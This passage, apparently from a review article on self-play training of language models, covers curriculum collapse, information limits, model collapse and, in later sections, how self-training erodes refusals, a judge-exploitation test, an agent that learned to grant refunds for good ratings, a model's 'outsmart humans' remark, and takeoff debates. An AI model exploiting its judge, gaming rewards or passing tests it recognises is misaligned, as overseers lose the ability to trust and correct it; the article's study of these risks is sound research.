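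The choice of training algorithm can therefore decide whether a setter is useful, even when the setter, the guide and the proof checker are the same. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO might still work with an added reward for variety or a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but they did not test either. Such penalties may not always be enough, since they did not prevent a fall in accuracy in a study of code training that Chen and colleagues describe. Accuracy in that study rose and then fell within a single run, sometimes almost to zero, although the reward was a genuine test of correctness.

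### Tasks that become copies of one another

A setter can also stop being useful even if its questions aren't contorted. Once it finds a type of question that earns a good reward, it has an incentive to keep writing that type. In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) measured this repetition in R-Zero by sorting about 12,500 human-written competition problems into 128 clusters of similar meaning, then assigning each generated question to its nearest cluster.

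| Setter | Clusters in use | Share of questions in the ten largest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61.2% |
| Trained with R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Trained with Prism, Mishra's method | 107 | 42.4% |

Training with R-Zero made the questions less varied than those of the untrained model. More than a third fell into a single cluster, which consisted almost entirely of versions of one exercise. The task is to find the smallest n that makes a polynomial such as xⁿ + … + x + 1 divisible by a second polynomial, and usually only the second polynomial changes between versions.

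R-Zero penalises repetition, but it compares only the wording of questions within one batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies two gaps in this approach. The penalty keeps no record of earlier rounds, so the setter can return to the kinds of question it used before. It also treats differently worded questions as different even if they require the same reasoning. For example, one question might describe chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 28 legs, and another motorcycles and cars that make 10 vehicles with 28 wheels. The two share few words but lead to the same pair of equations.

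Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the most similar ones from earlier rounds. In R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during training. The official repetition penalty fell over the same period, which would have misled anyone monitoring it into thinking the questions were becoming more varied.

A setter can also copy the theorem in its own prompt. *CompassPlay*, which uses the same 3,323 Lean theorems, replaces the difficulty reward with a measure of what the solver would learn. The setter gets a higher reward when training on a proof of its new theorem would shift the solver's weights in the same direction as training on a proof of a theorem the solver has already proved. The setter's prompt contains that proved theorem, so the surest way to get a match is to repeat it. By round 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for the reward were near-copies, and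 many changed only the names.

Multiplying the reward by one minus the overlap in wording kept the copying below 0.5%. After 150 rounds, the corrected method had solved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 for the ordinary difficulty reward, and it had reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. The speedup is the clearer benefit, because a difference of 21 theorems between single runs is too small to show a higher plateau.

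### Rewarding variety

Prism and R-Diverse both change R-Zero so that the setter earns more for unfamiliar questions. Prism keeps a running count of how many questions have fallen into each of the 128 clusters, with older questions counting for less. It multiplies the difficulty reward by

1 + 5 × exp(−n / n̄)

where n is the count for the question's cluster and n̄ is the average count. A question in an unused cluster earns six times the difficulty reward, one in an average cluster earns 2.8 times, and one in a heavily overused cluster gets almost no bonus. The difficulty reward is highest when 75% of the solver's answers agree and is zero outside the range from 50% to 90%, so the setter gains nothing from an exotic question that is far too hard. Each round also starts with a new setter copied from the latest solver, which discards the old setter's habits.

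Prism scored higher than R-Zero on all seven mathematics tests in the comparison, for example 61.25% against 57.27% on the AMC, an American school competition. On MATH-500, it scored 81.02% against 79.60%, a difference of about seven problems. These results call for caution. Mishra reports having rerun R-Zero under the same conditions, but five of its seven scores match those in *R-Diverse* to two decimal places, which suggests that they are published figures. The MATH-500 gain also depended heavily on the size of the bonus, and Prism's score fell below R-Zero's when the multiplier was 1 or 8 instead of 5. The experiments covered four rounds with one model of 4 billion weights. The clusters come from human-written problems, so the setter still relies on human work to define the areas of mathematics it explores.

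R-Diverse stores every suitable question from earlier rounds and penalises new ones that resemble them. To compare the reasoning rather than the wording, a second model turns each question into a short Python program that would solve it, replacing details such as chickens or cars with generic variables, and the system measures how similar the programs are. The solver also revisits old questions, which make up 30% of its training data, so that it doesn't forget earlier skills. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

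| Model size | Original | R-Zero, 3 rounds | R-Zero, 5 rounds | R-Diverse, 3 rounds | R-Diverse, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 42.58% | 49.07% | 42.9% | 50.68% | 52.59% |
| 8 billion weights | 49.18% | 54.69% | 53.1% | 55.40% | 56.46% |

By the fifth round, the smaller R-Zero model had lost nearly everything it had gained, while the R-Diverse model was still improving. Both methods take their answers from majority votes, so R-Zero's decline probably came partly from repetition and not only from wrong answers. Removing R-Diverse's memory of past questions lowered its score by 2.97 points, and comparing questions by their wording instead of by programs lowered it by 2.09.

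R-Diverse slows the decline in variety but does not fully prevent it. GPT-4o still judged 53% of the questions in the final round to be duplicates. The smaller model's gains also shrank, from 8.1 points over the first three rounds to 1.9 over the next two. The solver trained for only 75 steps across the five rounds, far too few to show whether the method would avoid a plateau in a run as long as that of Bailey and colleagues.

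### Conversations between copies of one model

Language models can also become repetitive without any training. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one for and one against. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the remainder reflected style more than subject. The debates began in much the same place, then drifted towards an end state characteristic of the model, whatever the topic. For Claude Haiku, this included commenting on the conversation itself.

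The same pattern appeared when the copies had no sides to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar states. This is better evidence than the paper's separation score, which is above one for every model. The score divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, so it exceeds one whatever the data. Even two models with identical patterns of replies would score about two.

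In some cases the subject matter converges as well. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's 2025 report of a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude Opus 4. More than 90% of open-ended conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to little more than symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies, so a small bias grows with every turn.

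Chen and colleagues connect this drift with the narrowing of setters. The comparison is suggestive because in both cases the model's own output becomes its next input, with little from outside to correct a growing bias. But the mechanisms differ, since a setter narrows because training rewards particular questions, whereas the weights in these conversations never change.

A different partner can change where a conversation ends. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each tended to move towards the other's usual end state, but Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners and GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. An outside check can also help. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round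 got the answers changing again.

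## Whether a closed loop can add knowledge

The ceiling that Bailey and colleagues fitted to their theorem-proving runs depended on the training setup, but another objection to self-play would apply to any setup. A closed loop trains a model on its own text, which cannot add information about the world that is missing from both the model and its checks. For example, more rounds of training will not supply last night's football results if the loop has no access to them.

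### The objection and the reply from chess

Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality. Let W be a fact about the world, X everything the loop starts with, and Y any text or weights that the loop computes from X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X leaves two teams equally likely to have won, Y does too. Sampling at random doesn't help, because the random numbers have nothing to do with the match. An outside check helps only if its results depend on W, in which case they count as part of the input.

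The inequality is a theorem, so the dispute is over what it implies. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the same reasoning seems to show that AlphaZero learned little or nothing. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are short, and apart from some random numbers they determine the final network. Yet that network contains megabytes of useful information about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces.

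The puzzle arises because the theory doesn't account for limits on computing power. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so an observer with unlimited computing power learns nothing from being told them, but any other observer learns something. In the same way, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find it by searching every line of play. Self-play stores a fast approximation of that search in the network's weights, which makes some of the rules' implicit consequences usable.

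Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes this cost into account. Among all programs that can predict the data X within a time limit, take the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer. The researchers estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data and adding up how far its loss at each step exceeds its final loss.

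They tested the idea on a row of 64 cells, each either on or off. A rule updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours, and the network has to predict the row after 48 updates. With rule 15, the network learned the pattern almost at once. With rule 30, the results looked random and the network made no progress. With rule 54, it kept improving with more computing power, and only this rule gave high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short, so how much there is to learn can depend heavily on which computation a loop runs.

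The chess reply therefore works wherever the answers follow from something the loop already has, such as axioms, a programming language or facts the model has read but never combined. It doesn't help with the football results, which don't follow from any of these.

### How much a check can add

Outside checks supply information too, but a pass-or-fail result supplies very little. If an attempt has a probability p of passing, the result carries at most

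−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits.

| Chance of success | Most information per check |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| 1 in 4 | 0.81 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 bits |

When success is rare, checking an answer provides little information because the check almost always fails, as expected. Suppose a question has 100 equally likely answers and only one is right. Checking one of them gives 0.08 bits on average, while seeing the right answer gives 6.64 bits, about 80 times as much. This is one reason to expect a model to learn hard problems faster from a teacher's answers than from trial and error. Even when success and failure are equally likely, a million checks provide at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

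The kind of information a loop gains also depends on how answers are checked. A laboratory test can reveal something new about the world. The result of checking a proof in Lean follows from the axioms, so it is new information only to an observer who could not have worked it out. A model's judgment of its own answer adds no outside information, but it can still help if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them.

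A verifier can also pass its own errors on to the model. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier discards whatever conflicts with its own estimate, and the model retrains on the rest. They proved that, for linear regression, the model's estimate eventually converges to the verifier's. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the end point. If the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 8, the model's estimate improves until it reaches 10, then gets worse as it moves on to 11.

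Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered images, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, its digits degenerated. The verifier in this theory is a person or a better model, so the model being trained gains knowledge that the verifier already had, much as a generator trained against a discriminator can at best match its data.

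### The learnable-information condition

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* uses epiplexity to state a condition for lasting improvement. When one model sets, solves and judges tasks, all three roles use the same pretrained weights, so switching roles creates no new information in the traditional sense. But setting a task can be much easier than solving it, and a solver can learn from that difference. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 takes less work than recovering the two factors from 8,633.

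A closed loop can add knowledge only if the learnable information in its own data increases from round to round. The paper measures this information as epiplexity, for a model with a given number of weights and amount of computation per answer. Tasks the model has mastered contain little of it, as do tasks whose structure is too complex for the model to distinguish from noise.

The paper derives three requirements from this. The setter and judge must improve along with the solver, or the tasks and marking will fall behind. The model must gain weights or use more computation on each answer, so that it can absorb more structure. The loop must also keep finding outside material suited to the solver's current level, because it will eventually exhaust a fixed collection.

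The evidence comes from small experiments with Absolute Zero's coding tasks. In one, a model with 3 billion weights trained for nine rounds. On tasks that asked for a program's input, the solver's average reward rose from 0.147 to 0.941. The estimated epiplexity of those tasks, meaning the amount of structure a model could learn from them, was about 49,000 bits in the first round, 183,000 in the eighth and 49,000 again in the ninth. A rising reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the tasks contain more to learn.

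The swings may partly come from the measurement, though. All nine estimates lie either near 49,000 bits or between 162,000 and 184,000. The method trains a model in several passes over the same data and reports the figure from the pass that gives the shortest total description. A small change in which pass is selected could therefore change the estimate a lot.

The researchers didn't build a loop that meets all three requirements, so it is unknown whether meeting them would prevent a plateau. The condition may also be stricter than necessary, since a solver could keep improving if each round offered as much new structure as the last. AlphaGo Zero improved over 40 days with only the rules of Go as outside material. The researchers acknowledge that some learnable structure may be useless for the tasks people care about.

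### Model collapse

A loop can also lose information it started with. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this "model collapse", which happens when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

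Limited sampling alone can cause this. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare bird, and each generation of the model trains on 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences mentions the bird, and a model that imitates them perfectly will then never mention it again. Since lost kinds of sentences can't return, eventually only one kind would remain. Real networks add other errors, because they can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best possible weights.

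Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a language model of 125 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. Later generations became worse at predicting real text and wrote some strange passages that the original model would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor. The team generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which may have reduced variety faster than ordinary sampling would.

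*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs if generated data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. In the example, the original sentences about the bird stay in the training set, so a later model can learn about it again. It is less clear how much real data a loop needs. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that a small fixed share is not enough and that loops need more than earlier work implied.

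Filtering also changes the outcome, because the next model no longer imitates everything the last one wrote. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a network learned arithmetic tasks from another network's answers. Without a filter, it did worse than the network that wrote them, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as that network had trained on. It did better than that network once the filter scored above about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 means choosing at random and 1 means a perfect verifier.

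*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. That can be true only of loops without an effective check, since AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on its own games and became superhuman. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that filtering can itself cause collapse when the filter is based on scarce, narrow data, because it removes variety that later generations need.

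### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning also selects from what the model already writes, so it might only make existing abilities more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but its pass@256, the expected share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, falls from almost 100% to 50%.

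Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

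Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the results. Yue and colleagues read the original model's successful attempts at 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a model distilled from a stronger teacher's reasoning beat the original at every number of attempts.

The more recent *What Broke & Why* (2026) also concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens a model without expanding what it can do. After training, a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score rose 2.1 points, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop could be a single problem, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks.

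Zhai, Shao and colleagues argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) that the answer depends on the task. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. For each kind of problem, the table shows how many out of 100 each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

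| Kind of problem | Original model | Imitation of worked examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the sequential questions, reinforcement learning gained five problems and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Across both kinds of search question, it gained ten and lost two, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The evidence for new abilities is therefore suggestive but not strong. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mostly shifted the model toward strategies it already used, and mainly improved how it used retrieved information.

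In long tasks, it is hard to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable one. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will complete it 35% of the time. Training has only made existing skills more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it was practically unable to solve before. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's first network played at random, so it could in principle have played a perfect game.

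Pass@256 is a useful test of whether training has widened the range of problems a model can solve in practice, but it can't show that the original model could never have solved a given problem. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning mainly improves selection on problems where the original model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence. This favours self-play loops in which the setter keeps tasks near that limit, provided the solver succeeds often enough to learn.

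### Pretraining without any data

Pretrained models have already learned from a vast amount of human text, which makes it hard to tell what a loop has added. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* avoids this problem by starting both the setter and the learner with random weights. The setter writes programs in a tiny language in which every string of symbols is a valid program, and the learner predicts what the programs output.

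Rewarding the setter for difficulty would fail because random bytes are maximally hard to predict but teach nothing. The researchers instead calculate how training on a program's output would change the learner's weights, and they reward the setter more when that change aligns with how the weights have moved over the second half of training so far. Sequences the learner has mastered would barely change its weights, and noise would push them in unrelated directions.

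The table shows the loss on natural data, in bits per byte, for learners with 1 million weights. Guessing evenly among all 256 byte values gives a loss of 8. In the "shuffled rewards" version, the researchers gave each program's reward to another program at random.

| Data | Random programs | Shuffled rewards | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
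| Formal mathematics | 7.39 | 4.39 | 3.38 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The full method was clearly best, but shuffling the rewards still left roughly three-quarters of the improvement over random programs. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from other parts of the method.

The learner also picked up some general skills. Given enough examples in its input, it could reverse strings and add pairs of numbers, though no one had trained it to do either. The setter found programs for the Fibonacci sequence within 512 rounds, whereas the researchers found none among 164 million random programs.

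As computing power C increased, the loss on natural data followed a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times the computation removed about 25% of the remaining distance to the floor, E. Published values for ordinary training on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, which correspond to about 10% to 20%. Self-play has a higher floor, however, so approaching it faster doesn't mean that self-play will catch up with ordinary training. The researchers distinguish universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, from contingent information, such as the words of English or the facts of history. Self-play can generate only universal structure, and the missing contingent information raises its floor.

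The method is still very far from ordinary pretraining. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, while GPT-3 had about 7,000 times as many. The small models trained on at most 34 billion tokens, with an input limit of 4,096. Ordinary large language models need roughly 1 bit per byte to predict web text. The small learner needed 5.34, about the same as a table of how often each character occurs. Natural data had a minor influence, since the researchers used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, but never to train the weights.

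Self-play may be more useful as preparation for ordinary training. A model with 24.4 million weights needed 320 million tokens of audio data to finish learning when it started from self-play, compared with 496 million when it started from random weights. By then its advantage in loss had narrowed considerably, and the comparison leaves out the self-play itself, which took much more computation. The researchers don't regard the method as a replacement for natural data, because a model can learn facts about a particular world only from contact with that world.

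## Whether safe behaviour survives repeated self-training

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but a self-play loop that rewards only correct programs or proofs doesn't reward a model for continuing to refuse them. If the loop uses a judge, the model may also learn to satisfy the judge in ways the loop's designers didn't intend.

### When the judge becomes the target

In the 2023 discussion of Pope's loop, in which a classifier C picks the answers that train the next model, one reply pointed out that the loop produces a model that maximises C's score. The model therefore inherits C's flaws and any ways of exploiting them. If developers build the next classifier from that model, later rounds have no obvious way to remove the flaws and may amplify them. On this view, C has to resist exploitation by the current model in every round, which few classifiers outside fields like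 chess could do.

It is less serious for a model to inherit a flaw in its safety judge than to exploit it. Suppose the judge fails to flag dangerous instructions when they appear inside a story, and training also rewards giving users what they ask for. A model that only inherits the flaw writes such stories about as often as before, while one that exploits it writes more of them because harmful answers in this form still earn a reward.

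*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. Separate reference judges score the model's answers during training, but their scores never affect its reward. The table illustrates this method with invented figures for 1,000 answers to harmful requests.

| | Before training | Flaw inherited | Flaw exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, according to a reference judge | 200 | 50 | 80 |
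| Harmful answers that the training judge passes | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Share of harmful answers that pass | 20% | 60% | 87.5% |
| Share of all answers that are harmful and pass | 4% | 3% | 7% |

The training judge catches 160 harmful answers from the starting model, 20 from the model in the second column and 10 from the exploiting model in the third, so the exploiting model looks safest by that count. The share of harmful answers that pass the judge rises for both trained models. Only the last row distinguishes them. It falls when training removes harmful answers the judge can detect, and rises when the model shifts towards harmful answers the judge misses. The test works only if the reference judge can detect what the training judge misses, and human auditors decide unclear cases.

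### Refusals before and after self-training

Most published measurements come from loops that had no safety judge to exploit. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested the models that Absolute Zero had produced from four Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion weights. All four gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests than the originals had. The team also ran the loop for 200 steps on two of the 7-billion-weight models, testing them every 10 steps on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The share of safe answers drifted downwards throughout.

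These results are a little hard to interpret because Absolute Zero started from base models, which had little tendency to refuse in the first place. Part of the decline may occur because a more capable model gives more usable answers to harmful requests. But Shao and colleagues found the same problem in SEAgent, a program that operates a computer and practises on increasingly hard tasks chosen to suit its current ability. In the examples they describe, SEAgent refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training, but carried out the instructions and clicked the links afterwards.

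In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with models that already refused almost every harmful request. They trained each for 500 steps and tested it on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, another public collection. The table shows refusal rates for EVOL-RL, a self-training method for mathematical reasoning.

| Model | Before | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.04% | 69.85% |
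| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.65% | 75.38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.22% | 72.13% |

Absolute Zero's method produced a similar decline. With 520 requests, chance could explain a few points at most, so falls of 23 to 29 points in refusal rates are real changes in these models. The rates fell 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps and had levelled off by the end. Liu and colleagues expect longer training to do more damage, but the levelling off gives little support for that.

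This is strong evidence that self-training can erode refusals, but weak evidence that models exploit their judges. Absolute Zero's rewards come from running programs and have nothing to do with safety. The more likely cause is that training never rewards a refusal. In Absolute Zero, a wrong answer in the right format scores −0.5 and a badly formatted answer scores −1, so a model that declined a task would probably get the lowest possible score. Training on thousands of such tasks could teach it to attempt whatever it is asked. Shao and colleagues also suggest that safety training is often shallow and therefore easy to erode.

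Any loss of safe behaviour may not be specific to self-play. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, even when people chose the data. Comparing self-play with an equal amount of training on human-written problems would show how much the self-made tasks add to the effect.

Small tests can also produce false alarms. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) put Qwen3-8B through three rounds of self-training on mathematics. Refusals appeared to fall by 10 points on a test with 10 harmful requests, but a single changed answer could cause that. A test with 50 requests did not confirm the drop. Three repeats gave falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and Xu and colleagues concluded only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points. Their result doesn't contradict that of Liu and colleagues, because their training was much lighter,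 with about 270 updates to a small set of added weights.

Agents can become less safe without any change to their weights. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that storing and reusing experience from harmless tasks made every tested model easier to misuse, though Claude 4.5 Sonnet was affected less than others. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent, built on a Qwen3 model with 480 billion weights, a summary of strategies from its earlier work. Its refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while the success rate of those requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Successful attacks rose by less than half as much as refusals fell, so refusal rates alone can overstate the danger. They can also understate it, since a model could become less honest while refusing as often as before.

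### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on Llama-3.1-8B. At step 132, while planning a deliberately difficult program, the model wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This single passage, which the researchers called an "uh-oh moment", is one of the most quoted warnings about self-play. The researchers reported several worrying passages from the same model and concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

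The passage is less alarming in context. The model was acting as the problem setter, which gets more reward when the solver fails, so its task was almost literally to outsmart another machine. The reference to less intelligent humans is stranger, but it may come from pretraining. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that, after reinforcement learning, scattered phrases such as "brain fart" and "nailed it" through its mathematics. *Ring-Zero* hypothesises that the model picked these up from internet forums. Boasts about outwitting humanity are also common in fiction and online arguments.

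Zhao and colleagues did not report how often such passages appeared before and after training, or whether the model acted on them. The example is a good reason to look for a change in the model's aims, but it doesn't show that one took place. The falling refusal rates are much better evidence of drift because they were measured on the same models with the same requests.

### Inspecting data that no person wrote

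In ordinary fine-tuning, people can read and screen the data before training. In self-play, most of the data does not exist until the run starts, and the next tasks depend on what the model has just learned. Absolute Zero's settings call for 192 new tasks at each step, or 38,400 over 200 steps. Reading them at one a minute would take 640 hours, not counting the solver's attempts.

Reviewing all of a model's self-generated training data might not prevent its safety from declining. Shao and colleagues found that safety declined even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A reviewer looking for dangerous material would have approved the tasks, because the harm came from their combined effect on the model.

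People can still inspect the filter, which is usually a short program that doesn't change during training, and see what it leaves out. In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues ban risky Python packages, which protects the computer running the code but does nothing to preserve refusals. They place no restrictions on the written descriptions that accompany some tasks.

Random samples of the tasks are useful for finding common faults. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty task if 1% of tasks share the fault, but only a 3% chance if one in 10,000 does. The reviewer must also recognise the fault, which gets harder when the tasks are too difficult for the reviewer to solve.

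Tests kept out of the training loop can reveal changes in the model that the loop's own data does not. They need enough requests to detect a moderate decline, and they should include repeated tests of an untrained copy for comparison. When Xu and colleagues tested an unchanged model twice on 200 mathematics problems, it appeared to learn six and forget nine, mainly because of how the computer grouped the requests.

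The loop's own statistics are a poor substitute for testing the model. In one of Xu and colleagues' runs, the majority vote that supplied the reward became more unanimous between two updates, and its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1%. Over the same period, the share of the model's test answers that were cut off for length rose from 47% to 96%.

### Keeping refusals during training

The most direct remedy is to make safety part of the training. Attacker-defender contests already do this, and *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) adds a store of past failures that the model trains on again. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trained a model with 1.4 billion weights to judge the safety of its own answers. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, its verdicts stayed about 86% accurate and did not collapse into a single verdict. When it chose among eight of its own answers, it reached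 98.2% on the safety measure, against 99.4% when a model about 86 times larger chose. Unbalanced examples gave worse results. The balanced results are encouraging for self-judging, but an outside safety judge scored the answers during training, so the model was not relying on its own verdicts.

A safety reward can also interfere with the main task. When Liu and colleagues added one to their loops, refusals fell less but the models gained less ability. The researchers had more success using the original model as a fixed reference.

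1. Before self-training, they broke the original model's internal activity into many separate features and found those that contributed most to refusals. These made up less than 2% of the total.
2. They tested whether the features mattered. Switching them off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing randomly chosen features had no consistent effect.
3. During self-training, they subtracted a penalty from the training objective. The penalty grew as the chosen features moved away from their original values, while the other features could change freely.

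Refusal rates stayed above 95% in all three models, and ability improved about as much as with ordinary self-training. Tests on a 9-billion-parameter model and on runs of up to 5,000 steps gave the same result. It is less clear how often the method causes needless refusals of harmless requests. The paper gives the strength of the penalty as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. At the higher setting, it reports only that these refusals stayed below 18%, and a rate near that limit would make the method hard to use in practice.

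The accompanying proof limits how far refusal rates can change if the penalty stays small. It does not guarantee that the penalty will stay small, or that the original model's refusals were right. A fixed reference also preserves the original model's mistakes and offers no guidance on dangerous requests that the original model could not have understood.

Repairing a model afterwards seems harder. Shao and colleagues gave an Absolute Zero model a short round of safety training, which raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. That would be 13 more safe answers across HarmBench's 400 requests. The paper recommends keeping tested earlier versions so that a developer can return to one instead.

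### Whether drift is slow enough to correct

Pope's essay on evolution and AI, which prompted the 2023 discussion, gives a reason to expect that people could intervene. A human brain takes billions of learning steps for each step of evolution, so evolution could not correct what people learned along the way. AI developers can check a model as often as they choose and intervene whenever they want. If a judge's errors also limit each round's gains, as Pope expects in most fields, problems should appear gradually enough to correct. Pope has also argued that the laws governing training are not an opponent looking for weaknesses, but accepts that a misaligned AI would be one.

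The steady decline in the Absolute Zero models fits this picture, since a test every 10 steps would have caught it early. Other failures were more sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that remembered how users had rated its actions. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By the next test, 10 rounds later, its safety had collapsed because it had learned to give refunds to get good ratings. The test had only 10 questions, but this is a clear case of a system exploiting its judge.

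In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that safe behaviour in current systems is some evidence of robustness, but argues that expecting it to carry over to much more capable systems assumes the point in dispute. The experiments on self-training can't settle whether it will carry over. Frequent checks work only while the tests can detect what has gone wrong, and a model that had learned to recognise the tests could pass them without being safe.

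## Whether stable self-play would mean rapid takeoff

AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman Go in days, and people have argued since 2017 about whether a general AI system could improve as quickly. If it could, developers would have far less time to notice and correct a fault than they had in the experiments on refusals.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated "foom", a nickname for a takeoff so fast that one AI system overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could bring sudden gains in many fields at once. Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies.

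In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view that takeoff could be rapid. The program played better without the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries. It had a simpler design than earlier versions, and a single laboratory had built it. In about two years, computer Go had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far beyond human strength. Most of Yudkowsky's earlier argument concerned AI systems that improve their own design, but computer Go made a similar jump without doing so.

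Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a player needs no outside facts. He replied that people had still needed centuries to learn to play it well. He argued that anyone who expects slow progress elsewhere must assume that the wider world contains vital facts that even a very fast learner could not pick up quickly.

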